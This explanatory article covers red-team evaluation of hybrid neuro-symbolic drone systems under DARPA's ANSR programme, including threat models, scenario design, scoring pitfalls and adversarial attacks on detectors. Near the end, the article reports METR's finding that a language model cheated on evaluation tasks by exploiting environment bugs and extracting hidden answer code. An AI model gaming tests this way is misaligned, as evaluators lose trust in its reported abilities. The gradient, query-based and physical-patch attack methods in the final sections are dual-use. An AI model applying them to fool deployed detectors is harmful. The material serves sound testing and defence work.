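# Red-team evaluation of hybrid AI systems: testing claims of robustness, generalisation and assurance

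## Hybrid AI, its three claims and the red team that tests them

In a red-team evaluation of a hybrid AI system, a group separate from the developers (the red team) tries to make the system fail or to show that the developers' claims about it do not hold. A hybrid AI system combines learned components, which are trained on data, with symbolic components, which use explicit rules, maps, logic or programs. Engineers call the system neuro-symbolic when the learned part is a neural network. Self-driving cars and drones are obvious candidates for this design because they must interpret camera images and follow rules about where they may go. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) included a red team in its research programme on such systems, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which it announced in 2022.

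### A drone that looks for a red car

*NEUSIS* (2024) presents a system for a drone that must find a red car in a residential neighbourhood within a time limit while staying out of keep-out zones. An operator supplies a short description, such as "a red SUV vehicle", and the drone searches on its own. The developers built the system with ANSR funding and ran it in a simulator.

A drone of this kind needs a detector, a world model, a planner and, for safety, a run-time monitor. The detector is a neural network that takes in a camera image and outputs a label, a position in the image and a confidence score for each object it detects. Other software converts the position in the image into a position on the ground. The symbolic world model stores these objects, each with a probability that it is the target, alongside what the developers knew beforehand, such as the outlines of buildings and keep-out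 zones. The planner reads the world model, never the image, and picks the next place to look and a route to it. The run-time monitor checks the system in flight and triggers a safe fallback, such as hovering or landing, when something looks wrong.

The world model is useful because it can combine weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone starts with a probability of 0.1 that the car on a certain driveway is the target, and that the detector reports a match in 90% of frames if the car is the target and in 20% if it is not. One report multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, from 1:9 to 1:2, or a probability of one third. A second report raises the probability to 0.69 and a third to 0.91. This calculation is valid only if the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame. A detector that mistakes a red tarpaulin for a car will probably do so in every frame from the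 same angle. After three such frames, the world model's probability will rise to 0.91 on what amounts to a single observation, and the planner, though working correctly, will send the drone to the tarpaulin.

Some designs sharply separate the neural and symbolic parts. In *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026), a system that picks landing sites for drones, perception produces a scene graph, a record of the objects in view and the relations between them, and logical rules use that graph to score possible landing regions. People settled the rules before flight, with a language model helping to draft them, and no neural network takes part in the assessment. An engineer can therefore trace each score back through the rules. But the trace begins at the scene graph, so if perception has labelled a pond as grass, the rules may score the pond as a good landing site and the trace won't reveal the error.

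In other hybrids, the network and the symbolic part influence each other. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a taxonomy by Yu and colleagues with three groups. In "learning for reasoning", the network turns raw data into symbols or narrows a symbolic solver's search. The red-car drone belongs to this group. In "reasoning for learning", rules guide the network's training or restrict its outputs. In "learning-reasoning", each part's output feeds the other. The survey's example is a safety shield, a rule-based checker that engineers derive from a formal safety specification. A shield placed after the network replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, while a shield placed before it gives the network only safe actions to choose from.

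The arrangement of a hybrid's neural and symbolic parts affects how to test it. Renkhoff and colleagues found that existing methods can partly test the two parts separately, but that some hybrids need adjusted or new methods.

### What developers claim, and what would count against it

DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the call for proposals that opened the programme, predicted that hybrids would be robust, generalise to new situations and supply evidence for assurance. Observations could contradict any of these claims.

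A system is robust if it still performs acceptably when something disturbs its inputs or conditions, by chance or on purpose. Developers and testers must first agree on what is acceptable. *Shrinking POMCP* (2024), which presents a planner for a similar search, scores the drone on completeness, the percentage of all the facts about the targets that it reported correctly, and accuracy, the percentage of its reports that were correct. If the drone reported the red car at noon but missed it in evening glare, or after somebody had laid a patterned sheet over the bonnet, even though a person could still pick it out in the same images, that would count against the drone's robustness.

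Generalisation means keeping acceptable performance in situations that differ from those used in development. For example, the drone's developers may have trained it in neighbourhoods with straight streets and parked cars, while the test has curved streets and a moving red car. A marked fall in its scores would count against the claim, provided the new neighbourhood is no harder to search than the old ones. Twice the tree cover, for instance, would make any searcher do worse. The distinction between generalisation and robustness is not sharp, because it depends on how the drone was trained. Rain is a disturbance for a drone trained in all weathers, but a new situation for one trained only in sunshine.

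An assurance claim differs from the other two because it concerns the evidence as well as the drone. It is a statement about safety or performance that the developers offer to support with evidence, for instance that the drone never enters a keep-out zone while the wind stays below a stated speed. The assured region is the set of conditions for which they say they have shown this. A single entry into a keep-out zone in a light wind refutes the claim, whereas an entry in a gale may only contradict some other estimate the developers gave of the risk in gales. The developers can also lose their grounds for the claim even if the drone flies well, for example if their proof assumes that the map is accurate and the map is out of date.

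*Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (2024) describes a drone controller whose first proof of correctness applied only at low speeds. The researchers wrote the controller for a simulated neighbourhood, which they represented as a grid, and verified that it navigated correctly under certain assumptions. One was that the drone never moved more than one tile at a time. At higher speeds the drone broke this assumption, so the proof, though correct, no longer applied. The drone then violated safety requirements and also liveness requirements, which demand that it eventually reaches its destination. After the researchers added run-time monitors and verified the controller again with the monitors in place, the drone could fly faster without loss of safety.

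### Why DARPA proposed hybrids

The 2022 argument started from the success of an earlier DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy. That programme had produced tools for finding faults in machines with learned components, monitors for catching odd behaviour in operation, and a framework for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link assurance claims to evidence. Engineers could now find defects faster, but in DARPA's view they could repair a learned component only by retraining it, with no guarantee that this would remove the defect or help the component to generalise. A developer who finds that a detector misses red cars in shade can add a thousand pictures of shaded red cars and train it again, and still not know whether the fault has gone or has moved to red cars under streetlights.

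Monitors do not close this gap either. A monitor with a safe fallback can keep a drone from crashing, but DARPA objected that a brittle learned component triggers the fallback so often that the mission fails. To use invented figures again, if the monitor has a 5% chance of aborting the search for the car on any one street, independently of the others, the drone will complete a search of 20 streets with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

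DARPA also did not want to go back to purely symbolic systems. Rules are easy to inspect and analyse, but they cope badly with noisy, high-dimensional sensor data and often don't cover unforeseen events. DARPA pointed to Cyc, a long-running effort to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which had tens of millions of rules and was still inadequate for many real tasks.

DARPA hypothesised that many weaknesses of machine learning arise because learned systems cannot take in background knowledge and treat each data set as unconnected to any other. On this view, a system that also had knowledge of streets, vehicles and physics would need less data and fail in fewer strange ways. DARPA cited two recent results in support. In one, a learning method produced policies in the form of small, checkable programs, which did not crash in an unfamiliar environment. In the other, symbolic reasoning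 corrected a neural network's estimates of how objects lie in a scene, in several cases improving on the baseline by 30 to 40%. Both results concerned specific applications, so they make the hypothesis plausible but do not show whether it holds for a complete drone on a full mission.

In 2022 DARPA also argued that the trend towards ever larger models was unsustainable, and ill suited to military users with little data and computing power. That argument has fared less well, as the Pentagon has since put money into the trend. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* reports that the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes of "frontier AI capabilities", and then equivalent contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The argument about repair does not depend on this one. A larger detector may miss fewer cars, but its developers still need a way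 to know that they have fixed the misses they find.

### The programme and its red team

ANSR calls a system trustworthy if it meets three conditions, which appeared in the original call and are repeated on the programme's web page, DARPA's *ANSR*. The system must be robust to "domain-informed and adversarial perturbations", meaning realistic changes in its surroundings and deliberate attacks. An assurance framework must support it by creating and analysing different kinds of evidence about safety and risk. Its behaviour must also be predictable with respect to some specification and to models of "fitness", a term the definition does not explain. Generalisation is not one of the conditions, although DARPA listed it among the things to evaluate. The agency conceded that trustworthiness is hard to quantify and made measuring it a research topic for the evaluator.

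The guiding task is a larger version of the search for the red car. A person marks out an area of interest in a dense, busy urban area, and a drone surveys it without further help and builds a common operating picture, a shared map of who and what is where. The drone also carries an "effects" payload, a weapon or other means of acting on a target, and a human supervises its use. DARPA cited this payload as a reason to demand strong guarantees against collision. DARPA divided the work into four technical areas, and its *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the teams.

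| Technical area | Task | Teams named in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Algorithms and Architectures | Build hybrid algorithms for perception, planning and control | UCLA, University of Central Florida, SRI International, Monash, Carnegie Mellon, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
| TA2, Specification and Assurance | Derive evidence that the algorithms meet their specifications; map the assured regions and estimate the risk outside them | SRI International, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
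| TA3, Platforms and Capability Demonstration | Supply the drone platform, the challenge problems and the demonstrations | Systems & Technology Research |
| TA4, Assurance Assays and Evaluation | Build the test harness, evaluate the other areas' work and act as red team | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

The Applied Physics Laboratory appears only as an evaluator, while all four teams that produce assurance evidence also build algorithms. DARPA wanted TA4 to test the validity of assurance claims, and of the assurance case as a whole, through adversarial evaluation. Bidders had to explain how they would attack hybrid algorithms that did not yet exist, and how they would deceive the learned components under any conditions the mission might bring. The TA4 team was also to develop benchmarks for perception, planning and control, identify baselines and refine the programme's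 metrics.

DARPA set a target of less than 5% degradation, meaning the loss of performance between the baseline scenarios used in training and semantic variations of them. The evaluator creates these variations by making meaningful changes to the scene, such as other types of vehicle or other movements, rather than changing pixel values. A poor system could meet this target alone, since a drone that finds one car in ten both on familiar streets and elsewhere shows no degradation. DARPA also asked for an order-of-magnitude improvement over current baselines on measures of the mission itself, such as the completeness and accuracy of the operating picture.

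The programme has three phases. In Phase 1 (18 months), the teams were to develop separate pieces in simulation, each with some of the difficulty removed: manoeuvring with perfect perception, recognising activities while a human guided the drone, and building the operating picture with both kinds of help. A planner given perfect perception never has to handle perception errors, so errors that pass from one part to the next could appear only in Phase 2 (15 months). That phase joins the pieces into a closed loop, so that the drone's movements determine what it sees next. Phase 3 (15 months) ends in a live exercise at military facilities.

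The phases run until early January 2027 if counted from DARPA's budgeting date of 5 January 2023, so ANSR would be in the last months of Phase 3 in October 2026. The public record is consistent with that schedule but does not confirm it. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024), which describes the programme's simulator, reports an interim Phase 1 evaluation and treats Phase 2 as still to come. Budget figures reproduced by Forecast International show funding rising from $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then dropping to $4 million in 2026. The firm's analyst attributes the drop to a reorganisation of budget lines and, probably, the approaching end of the programme. The web page carried no notice of completion in February 2026. Neither the page nor Forecast International gives a result from the live exercise or a measured value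 to compare with the 5% target.

By then DARPA had begun to promote a newer programme in the same field. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, presented it as exploratory research into foundations for learning and reasoning with high assurance. CLARA uses the word "assurance" more narrowly than ANSR does. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines it as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated logical proofs and vetted building blocks of logic. ANSR's teams may also offer test results and risk estimates where no proof is available, so a red team has more kinds of evidence to check.

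### How red teaming differs from other tests

Benchmark testing scores every system on the same fixed set of tasks, so that anyone can compare the results. A red team chooses each test based on the last one and targets the areas where the system seems weakest. This makes it good at finding failures, but its results are a poor guide to how often those failures would occur in ordinary use.

Formal verification proves that a mathematical model of a system meets a stated requirement in every case the model covers. A red team can test only some cases, but it tests the system itself, so it can discover that the model omits something or that the requirement was wrong.

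A cyber penetration test is an attempt to break into computers or networks through faults in software, settings or passwords. DARPA likened its adversarial evaluation to red teaming for cyber assurance. An attacker might well try to break into the search drone's computer, but a red team can also defeat the drone by parking a red van where the detector will mistake it for the car.

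## Building the test: the threat model, the scenarios and the scoring

Before running any tests, a red team specifies the claim it will test, writes the threat model, defines the allowed scenarios, and chooses baselines and scores. It then freezes the system under test and runs it. The order matters because anyone who picks the scoring rule after seeing the results can usually find one that suits them. No official US military procedure prescribes these steps. DARPA's March 2025 slides (DARPA, 2025) list the phases of the Defense Department's cyber testing, from understanding the requirements to a final adversarial assessment, and note that no phases existed for red teaming the security of AI.

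### Fixing the claim

The claim "The drone finds cars in unfamiliar neighbourhoods" is too vague to test. A testable version might cover any suburb of up to 500 by 500 metres, in daylight and in wind below 8 metres per second. It would state that under these conditions the drone reports the red car's position to within 5 metres and within five minutes in at least 60% of missions, and never enters an active keep-out zone. The developers and the red team may still disagree about whether dusk counts as daylight, but they can settle that before testing starts.

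A percentage target also needs a formula. ANSR's target is less than 5% degradation. If the drone succeeds in 60% of baseline missions and 56% of varied ones, its success rate has fallen by 4 percentage points, which meets the target, but by 6.7% relative to the baseline (4/60), which misses it.

The claim should also suit the decision the test will inform. The newsletter article *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* makes this point about red teaming in general. A buyer choosing between two detectors needs a comparison under equal conditions, while an official deciding whether the drone may fly without a standby pilot needs to know how it behaves when things go wrong.

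### Writing the threat model

The threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. Without one, the red team can always win by throwing a blanket over the camera, and the developers can always reply that nobody would do that. Here are two invented attackers for the red-car search:

| | Car thief | Opponent with a copy of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The drone fails to report the car | The drone reports a decoy as the car |
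| Knowledge | Has seen the drone fly and knows it has a camera | Has the detector's parameters, but not the flight plan |
| Can change | The car's covering and parking place | The appearance of other vehicles nearby |
| Budget | One evening and household materials | Weeks of computing, but no trial against the real drone |

The attacker's budget is separate from the red team's. A red team may try 10,000 patterns in a simulator before it finds one that makes a van a convincing decoy. This fairly tests the threat from the opponent with the detector, who could run the same search, but it exaggerates the danger from the thief.

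In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) recommend building the threat model from public information and the system owner's disclosures, so that the team can concentrate on promising attacks. They distinguish open-box attacks, where the attacker has complete access to a model's parameters, from closed-box attacks, where the attacker cannot see inside the model. However, a closed-box attacker who can send enough queries may be able to extract a working copy of the model and use it to prepare open-box attacks. A threat model that specifies closed-box access should therefore also include the number of queries the attacker is allowed.

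A hybrid system gives attackers more to change. The threat model for a neural network alone might cover camera images and training data, but the search drone also relies on a map, a list of keep-out zones and prior probabilities for the target's location. If some of those priors come from sightings phoned in by the public, anyone can send the drone to the wrong end of the neighbourhood by reporting a false sighting.

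Some claims involve no attacker. To test the drone in bad weather, the red team replaces the attacker's goal and knowledge with a list of conditions and their limits, such as the thickest fog in which an operator would still launch.

### Defining the allowed scenarios

ANSR's simulator, HAMERITT (Hybrid AI Mission Environment for Rapid Training and Testing), splits every scenario into two files, as *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* explains. The mission file contains the briefing, which gives the objective, the limits in space and time, the prior beliefs about the target's location and a description of its surroundings. The simulation file defines the simulated world through the starting positions and paths of everything that moves, the weather, the drone's sensors and any disturbances, such as camera noise. A red team can therefore make a mission harder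 by changing either the world or the briefing.

The simplest missions are searches of an area or a route. HAMERITT also has short pursuit scenes. In one, two pedestrians chase the red car, which then drives off, and the drone must keep the car in view and find it again if it disappears.

An *area of interest* in the mission file is a region where the operators expect to find the target. It is a soft constraint, so the drone may fly outside it. A *keep-out zone* is a hard constraint, and any flight path that crosses its boundary breaks the rules. Both can have start and end times. HAMERITT's developers use timed keep-out zones to make searches harder, for example by closing two streets to the drone for exactly as long as two target cars drive along them. The red team should decide in advance whether a drone that is hovering over a street when the zone there becomes active has broken the rule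 without moving, or has some seconds to leave.

*Area priors* divide an area of interest into smaller regions and give the probability that each contains the target. In HAMERITT's illustrated example, the target is in the region with the highest prior. If that were true of every test mission, a planner would do very well by searching only that region. If the priors are well calibrated, a target should be in a region with a prior of 0.05 about one time in twenty. The red team can first check that the priors in the test set are calibrated, and then add missions with misleading priors as a separate condition.

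The mission file may also describe the scene around the target, to distinguish it from similar cars. HAMERITT writes these descriptions as relations, such as a white garage with one door to the right of car 123, where "right" is relative to the direction the car faces. If a red team turns the car around on its driveway to show the camera a different side, the garage is on the car's left and the description is false. The team will think it has tested only the detector's response to a new angle, but it has also given the reasoning component false information. Any change to the simulation file therefore needs to be checked against the mission file.

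The mission must also remain possible. A few badly placed keep-out zones, a tree and some fog can hide the car for the whole five minutes, and the red team then learns nothing about the drone from its failure. To screen out such scenarios, the red team can give a skilled human pilot the same camera and restrictions, or have a program that knows the car's position search for a legal route to a clear view of it.

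For ANSR's first evaluation, HAMERITT supplied more than 9,000 scenario variations. They varied the drone's position, altitude and path, as well as snow, rain, dust, fog, wind, foliage and camera noise. Three settings for each of these ten factors would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, of which 9,000 is about 15%. The variations can test how the drone copes with snow, which may hide a car's true colour, but they all took place in one suburban neighbourhood, so they can't test how it copes with an unfamiliar street plan. The ANSR teams used HAMERITT both to train and to test their systems, so the red team needs scenarios that the developers have never seen.

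### What perfect perception hides

HAMERITT let the teams develop perception and manoeuvre separately, in two "threads". In the perception thread, an offline planner flies the drone along safe paths that are guaranteed to bring every target into view, and the developers' software only has to recognise what is in the camera images. In the manoeuvre thread, the developers' software chooses the path, and the simulator supplies perfect perception by reporting a target's true location as soon as it is in the frame of one of the drone's cameras.

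This arrangement makes it easy to tell whose component is at fault, but the two scores cannot simply be combined into a score for the whole drone. Suppose the planner brings 90% of targets into the frame and the detector recognises 90% of the targets on its prepared paths. The complete drone may find fewer than 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them, because the planner is scored on whether the car is in the frame, not on how good the view is. If half of its views are poor, with the car small or half behind a tree, and the detector recognises only 50% of cars in such views, the drone will find 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 63%.

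Perfect perception also never raises a false alarm. The planner never has to decide whether to spend 20 seconds on a second look at a red tarpaulin, so the test doesn't show whether it would decide well. A red team that has to test the planner before the detector is ready can replace perfect perception with a simulated detector that makes mistakes. These mistakes should depend on the viewpoint, as in the tarpaulin example, or the test will be too easy.

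### Baselines and scores: the case of NEUSIS

NEUSIS, the red-car system from the start of this account, shows how much a result depends on the choice of baseline and score. It had five minutes to find up to four vehicles in an area of 500 by 500 metres, and a vehicle counted as found if the drone reported a position within 5 metres of it. NEUSIS achieved an average success rate of 61.82%, compared with 29.58% for the baseline, which combined back-and-forth sweeps of the area with YOLO-World, a detector that accepts text descriptions.

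The developers produced these results themselves, on scenarios they selected and against a baseline they assembled. VL4AI, a laboratory at Monash University, lists the work as a 2025 journal publication, but peer reviewers do not normally rerun the missions.

NEUSIS roughly doubled the baseline's success rate, from 29.58% to 61.82%. DARPA's target of an order-of-magnitude improvement cannot mean ten times the baseline's success rate, which would exceed 100%. If it means a tenth of the failures, NEUSIS falls short, as it cut the failure rate from 70.42% to 38.18%, a factor of 1.8.

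The success rate also has a weakness that the developers point out. One correct report is enough to find a vehicle, however many wrong reports the drone makes, and this helped the baseline, whose detector reported many cars that were not targets. For this reason they also calculated the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reports that are correct) and recall (the share of targets found):

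F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a drone finds three of four targets, a success rate of 75%. With three false reports, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.6. With 27, its precision falls to 0.1 and its F1 score to 0.18, but its success rate stays the same. The developers' own perception component beat YOLO-World by about 20% on the F1 score. The measure that decides the verdict should depend on how much harm a false report does. A search-and-rescue team may lose ten minutes checking the wrong car, but a false report from an armed drone could do far more harm.

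NEUSIS's developers ran ablations, experiments that remove or simplify parts of a system, to find out how much each part contributed. Each version in the table adds something to the one above it.

| Part under study | Version | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Basic reasoning about the scene | 59.78% |
| | plus averaging of repeated position estimates | 58.33% |
| | plus Bayesian filtering, which weighs uncertain evidence | 61.82% |
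| Planner, with true target positions supplied | Sweeps of areas on a random route | 20.83% |
| | plus choice of areas by location priors | 43.75% |
| | plus optimised visiting order and search times | 53.45% |
| | plus a new sweep pattern | 54.51% |

The planner gained most from the location priors, which more than doubled its success rate. This suggests that wrong priors may do more damage than any pattern a red team could paint on a car. Bayesian filtering raised the success rate by only about two points over basic reasoning, a difference that may or may not hold up in more test runs. It improved the frame-by-frame reports much more, raising their F1 score from 42.57% to 54.12%. A user who has to act on each report would therefore want the filter, but it might be unnecessary for just finding the car.

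Surprisingly, the table shows that the best planner succeeded only 54.51% of the time when given true target positions, less often than the complete system did with its own fallible perception. This is probably because the planner received positions only for targets within 25 metres, while a camera can pick out a car from farther away. If so, the planner's score is not an upper limit on what the whole system can do.

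Search times can also mislead. The simplest planner took 96 seconds on average to find its first target but only 70 seconds to find its third. The average for the third target includes only the missions in which the drone found three targets, and those were presumably easy. The developers therefore treat search times as comparable only between systems with equal success rates.

Another ANSR team used a score that inherently favoured its own planner. In its two-dimensional tests, *Shrinking POMCP* counted how many rounds of planning each method needed to find all the targets. The new planner issues a whole sequence of moves in each round, whereas the standard planner issues one, so the new planner could score better even if both flew the same route. The team's tests in the full simulator used better measures, including the number of false reports and latency, the average time between a change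 in a target and the drone's correct report of it. On average, 81% of the new system's reports were correct, against 57% for a baseline similar to the one NEUSIS was compared with.

### What NEUSIS gets for free

A red team can get good ideas for tests from a developer's list of assumptions. NEUSIS's developers acknowledge that it relies on accurate positions, voxel grids (maps that divide space into small cubes) and point clouds (sets of measured points in three dimensions). In effect, the simulator gives NEUSIS a true map of obstacles, true depth and perfect GPS.

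To test how the drone handles an out-of-date obstacle map, the red team can add a crane or a parked lorry to the simulation but not to the map. If the drone avoids the new obstacle, the team can then check whether it also registers that the obstacle blocks its view of the driveway behind, or wrongly marks that driveway as searched.

The test should add errors to the drone's depth readings to find how large an error it can tolerate. NEUSIS needs depth to convert a car's position in the image into a position on the ground. If the depth is wrong by 10%, a car 60 metres away will appear 6 metres from its true position along the line of sight, and a correct identification will count as a miss. The errors should vary from object to object, because real depth sensors have trouble with glass and thin wires.

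**GPS.** The team should test how far the drone's estimate of its own position can drift before it fails, and whether the drone detects the drift. A 4-metre error uses up most of the 5-metre allowance even before the detector makes a mistake. It could also put the drone inside a keep-out zone while the drone's own log records a legal flight, so the test harness should judge violations by the true position. If the threat model includes an attacker who can fake GPS signals, the team should test steady drift in a chosen direction as well as random noise.

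The red team should vary these inputs one at a time, then together. Errors that are harmless alone may be harmful when combined. For example, 3 metres of GPS error and 3 metres of depth error in the same direction add up to more than the allowance.

### Freezing the system and the harness

Before the scored runs, the developers hand over a frozen version of the system. The red team records the network weights, the planner settings, the maps, the confidence level at which the drone reports a target, and the simulator version, because even small settings can affect the results. NEUSIS, for example, found its first and second targets slightly later when it used its world model, because it waited for more confidence before reporting them. If a developer lowered that threshold halfway through the test, the system would report targets faster but make more false reports, and the combined results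 would not describe either version accurately.

Tuning raises a similar problem. *Shrinking POMCP* tried nine combinations of two planner settings on each of three kinds of prior map, and kept the best combination for each kind. That is reasonable in research, but the reported performance is that of a planner already tuned to the kind of map it faces. In a red-team evaluation, the developers would have to submit one combination for all maps, or a rule the system uses to choose one.

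Sometimes the team cannot safely attack the real system. Walter and colleagues evaluated the AI of Bauza, an uncrewed vessel of the University of Plymouth and the Royal Navy, but tried out attacks on its collision model on another boat carrying a mock-up of Bauza's software. This reduced the risk of damage and saved time, but the results then depended on how closely the mock-up matched the original. The team should record this dependence too.

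The test harness needs to be frozen as much as the system does, because changing it can greatly change the score. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best score with the Standard harness.

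ARC Prize regards both scores as valid measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. OpenAI had a stake in the choice of harness. In July, it blamed the official harness for the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including one of TNW's own, mixed the harnesses by comparing Astra's 99.9% from the adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between their Standard scores, 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

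A drone's test harness involves similar choices, such as whether the simulator's clock stops during planning. *Shrinking POMCP* runs 3,000 planning iterations for each decision. If the clock stops during those iterations, a five-minute mission allows five minutes of flying. If it keeps running, a slow computer could make the same software fail a mission it would otherwise complete.

### Running the test and dealing with cheating

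The red team starts with undisturbed baseline missions, partly to check that it can reproduce the developers' figures. If NEUSIS succeeded in only 40% of them, the team would first have to find out whether the harness or the original result was wrong. The team then runs the varied and attacked missions, and saves both scenario files and the random seed for each run so that the developers can replay every failure.

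It also needs rules for excluding runs. Simulator crashes are easy to handle if the team has agreed to repeat every crashed run, including those in which the drone was doing badly. Cheating is harder to handle. HAMERITT's programming interface exposes the true positions of targets and the boxes around them in the image, because developers need these labels for training. A system with access to these labels during the test could find every car without having to recognise it in the image. The red team should cut off this access, but it may discover a leak only after the runs.

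Suppose that in 100 missions the drone succeeds without using leaked positions in 50, succeeds by using them in 20 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 50% if the team counts the leaked successes as failures, 70% if it counts them as successes and 62.5% if it discards them. Discarding them may bias the result. If the drone used the leak mainly when the car was hard to see, the remaining 80 missions are easier than the original set.

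METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

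METR's standard practice is to treat cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Treating them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. The test had few long tasks to begin with, as only five of the 228 were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder.

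METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR also warned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A red team should therefore write down what the system may use, give the developers the same text, and decide before the first run how to score violations.

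## Attacking the learned components

The drone's detector is an obvious first target because most of the world model's information about the neighbourhood's cars comes from it. A small, carefully calculated change to an image can make a neural network give a wrong answer, even though a person would barely notice the difference. The altered image is called an *adversarial example*.

### The attacker's problem

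Let f be the network, x the image and y the right answer, say "red car". The loss L is a number that rises as the network's answer gets further from the right one. Developers train a network by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to raise the loss:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size the threat model allows. In much of the research, each colour value of each pixel can change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. The formula suits the car thief, for whom any wrong answer is enough. The opponent who wants the drone to report a van as the red car needs a *targeted* attack, which minimises the loss for the answer "red car" instead.

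The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write as a repeated step:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and Proj pulls back any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value.

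An invented detector uses only three pixels, each with brightness from 0 to 1. It calculates the score 10x₁ − 20x₂ + 5x₃ and reports a car if the score is above zero. The image (0.50, 0.40, 0.70) scores 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability of a car. With the standard loss, −ln(probability), the gradient is (−3.8, 7.6, −1.9), so the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second. One step with α = 0.02 gives (0.48, 0.42, 0.68). The score falls to −0.2 and the detector no longer reports a car. A second step would move each pixel 0.04 from its original value. If ε is 0.03, the projection limits each change to 0.03, giving (0.47, 0.43, 0.67), which scores −0.55.

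The first step moved each pixel by only 0.02, but the three effects added up to 0.02 × (10 + 20 + 5) = 0.7. A real image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, so far smaller changes to each one can add up to a large effect.

Tramèr and colleagues consider the choice of loss key to a good attack, because a higher loss should always mean a stronger attack. Suppose the detector draws several overlapping boxes around the red car. An attack that lowers their average confidence may leave one box above the reporting threshold, in which case the drone will still find the car. The attacker should lower the highest confidence instead.

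### Attacks without access to the gradient

An attacker who can query the detector but cannot see inside it can still estimate the gradient. In the three-pixel example, brightening the second pixel by 0.01 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3, so the attacker knows to brighten that pixel. If the detector returns only "car" or "no car", the attacker can start from an image that already fools it and move towards the original while the answer stays wrong. Both methods may need thousands of queries. An attacker who cannot query the detector can train a substitute network, attack that, and hope that the result also fools the real one.

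In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They attacked a small network that correctly classified 73% of the images in CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
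|---|---|
| The network itself | 65 |
| Its training data and its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) | 63 |
| Its architecture only | 58 |
| Its training data only | 57 |
| Neither | 55 |

Even the least informed attacker reduced the accuracy to 18%, so secrecy gave little protection. However, the images in CIFAR-10 are much alike, which may have made it unusually easy to build a good substitute. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the attacker's training data to imitate a different sensor, the attack weakened slightly, leaving an accuracy of 20%.

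### Patches that must work outdoors

The car thief cannot alter individual pixels in the drone's camera, but he can print a pattern and stick it on the bonnet. Such a *patch* has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. The attacker therefore looks for the patch p that does best on average:

maximise E[L(f(t(x, p)), y)] over all patches p the attacker could make

Here t is a random transformation that places the patch in the scene and then changes the distance, angle and light, and E is the average over these transformations. In practice, the attacker draws perhaps 30 random views, calculates the gradient for each, averages the gradients and takes a step. Researchers call this method *expectation over transformation*. In a well-known physical example, vision software classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle because of the pattern on it.

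Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches outdoors by filming a moving Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The attacker had complete knowledge of the three detectors. Patches added digitally to images from the detectors' own data sets reduced detection to nearly zero, but the printed patches were much less effective. At 100 feet (about 30 metres), detectors took the Jeep for two objects. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

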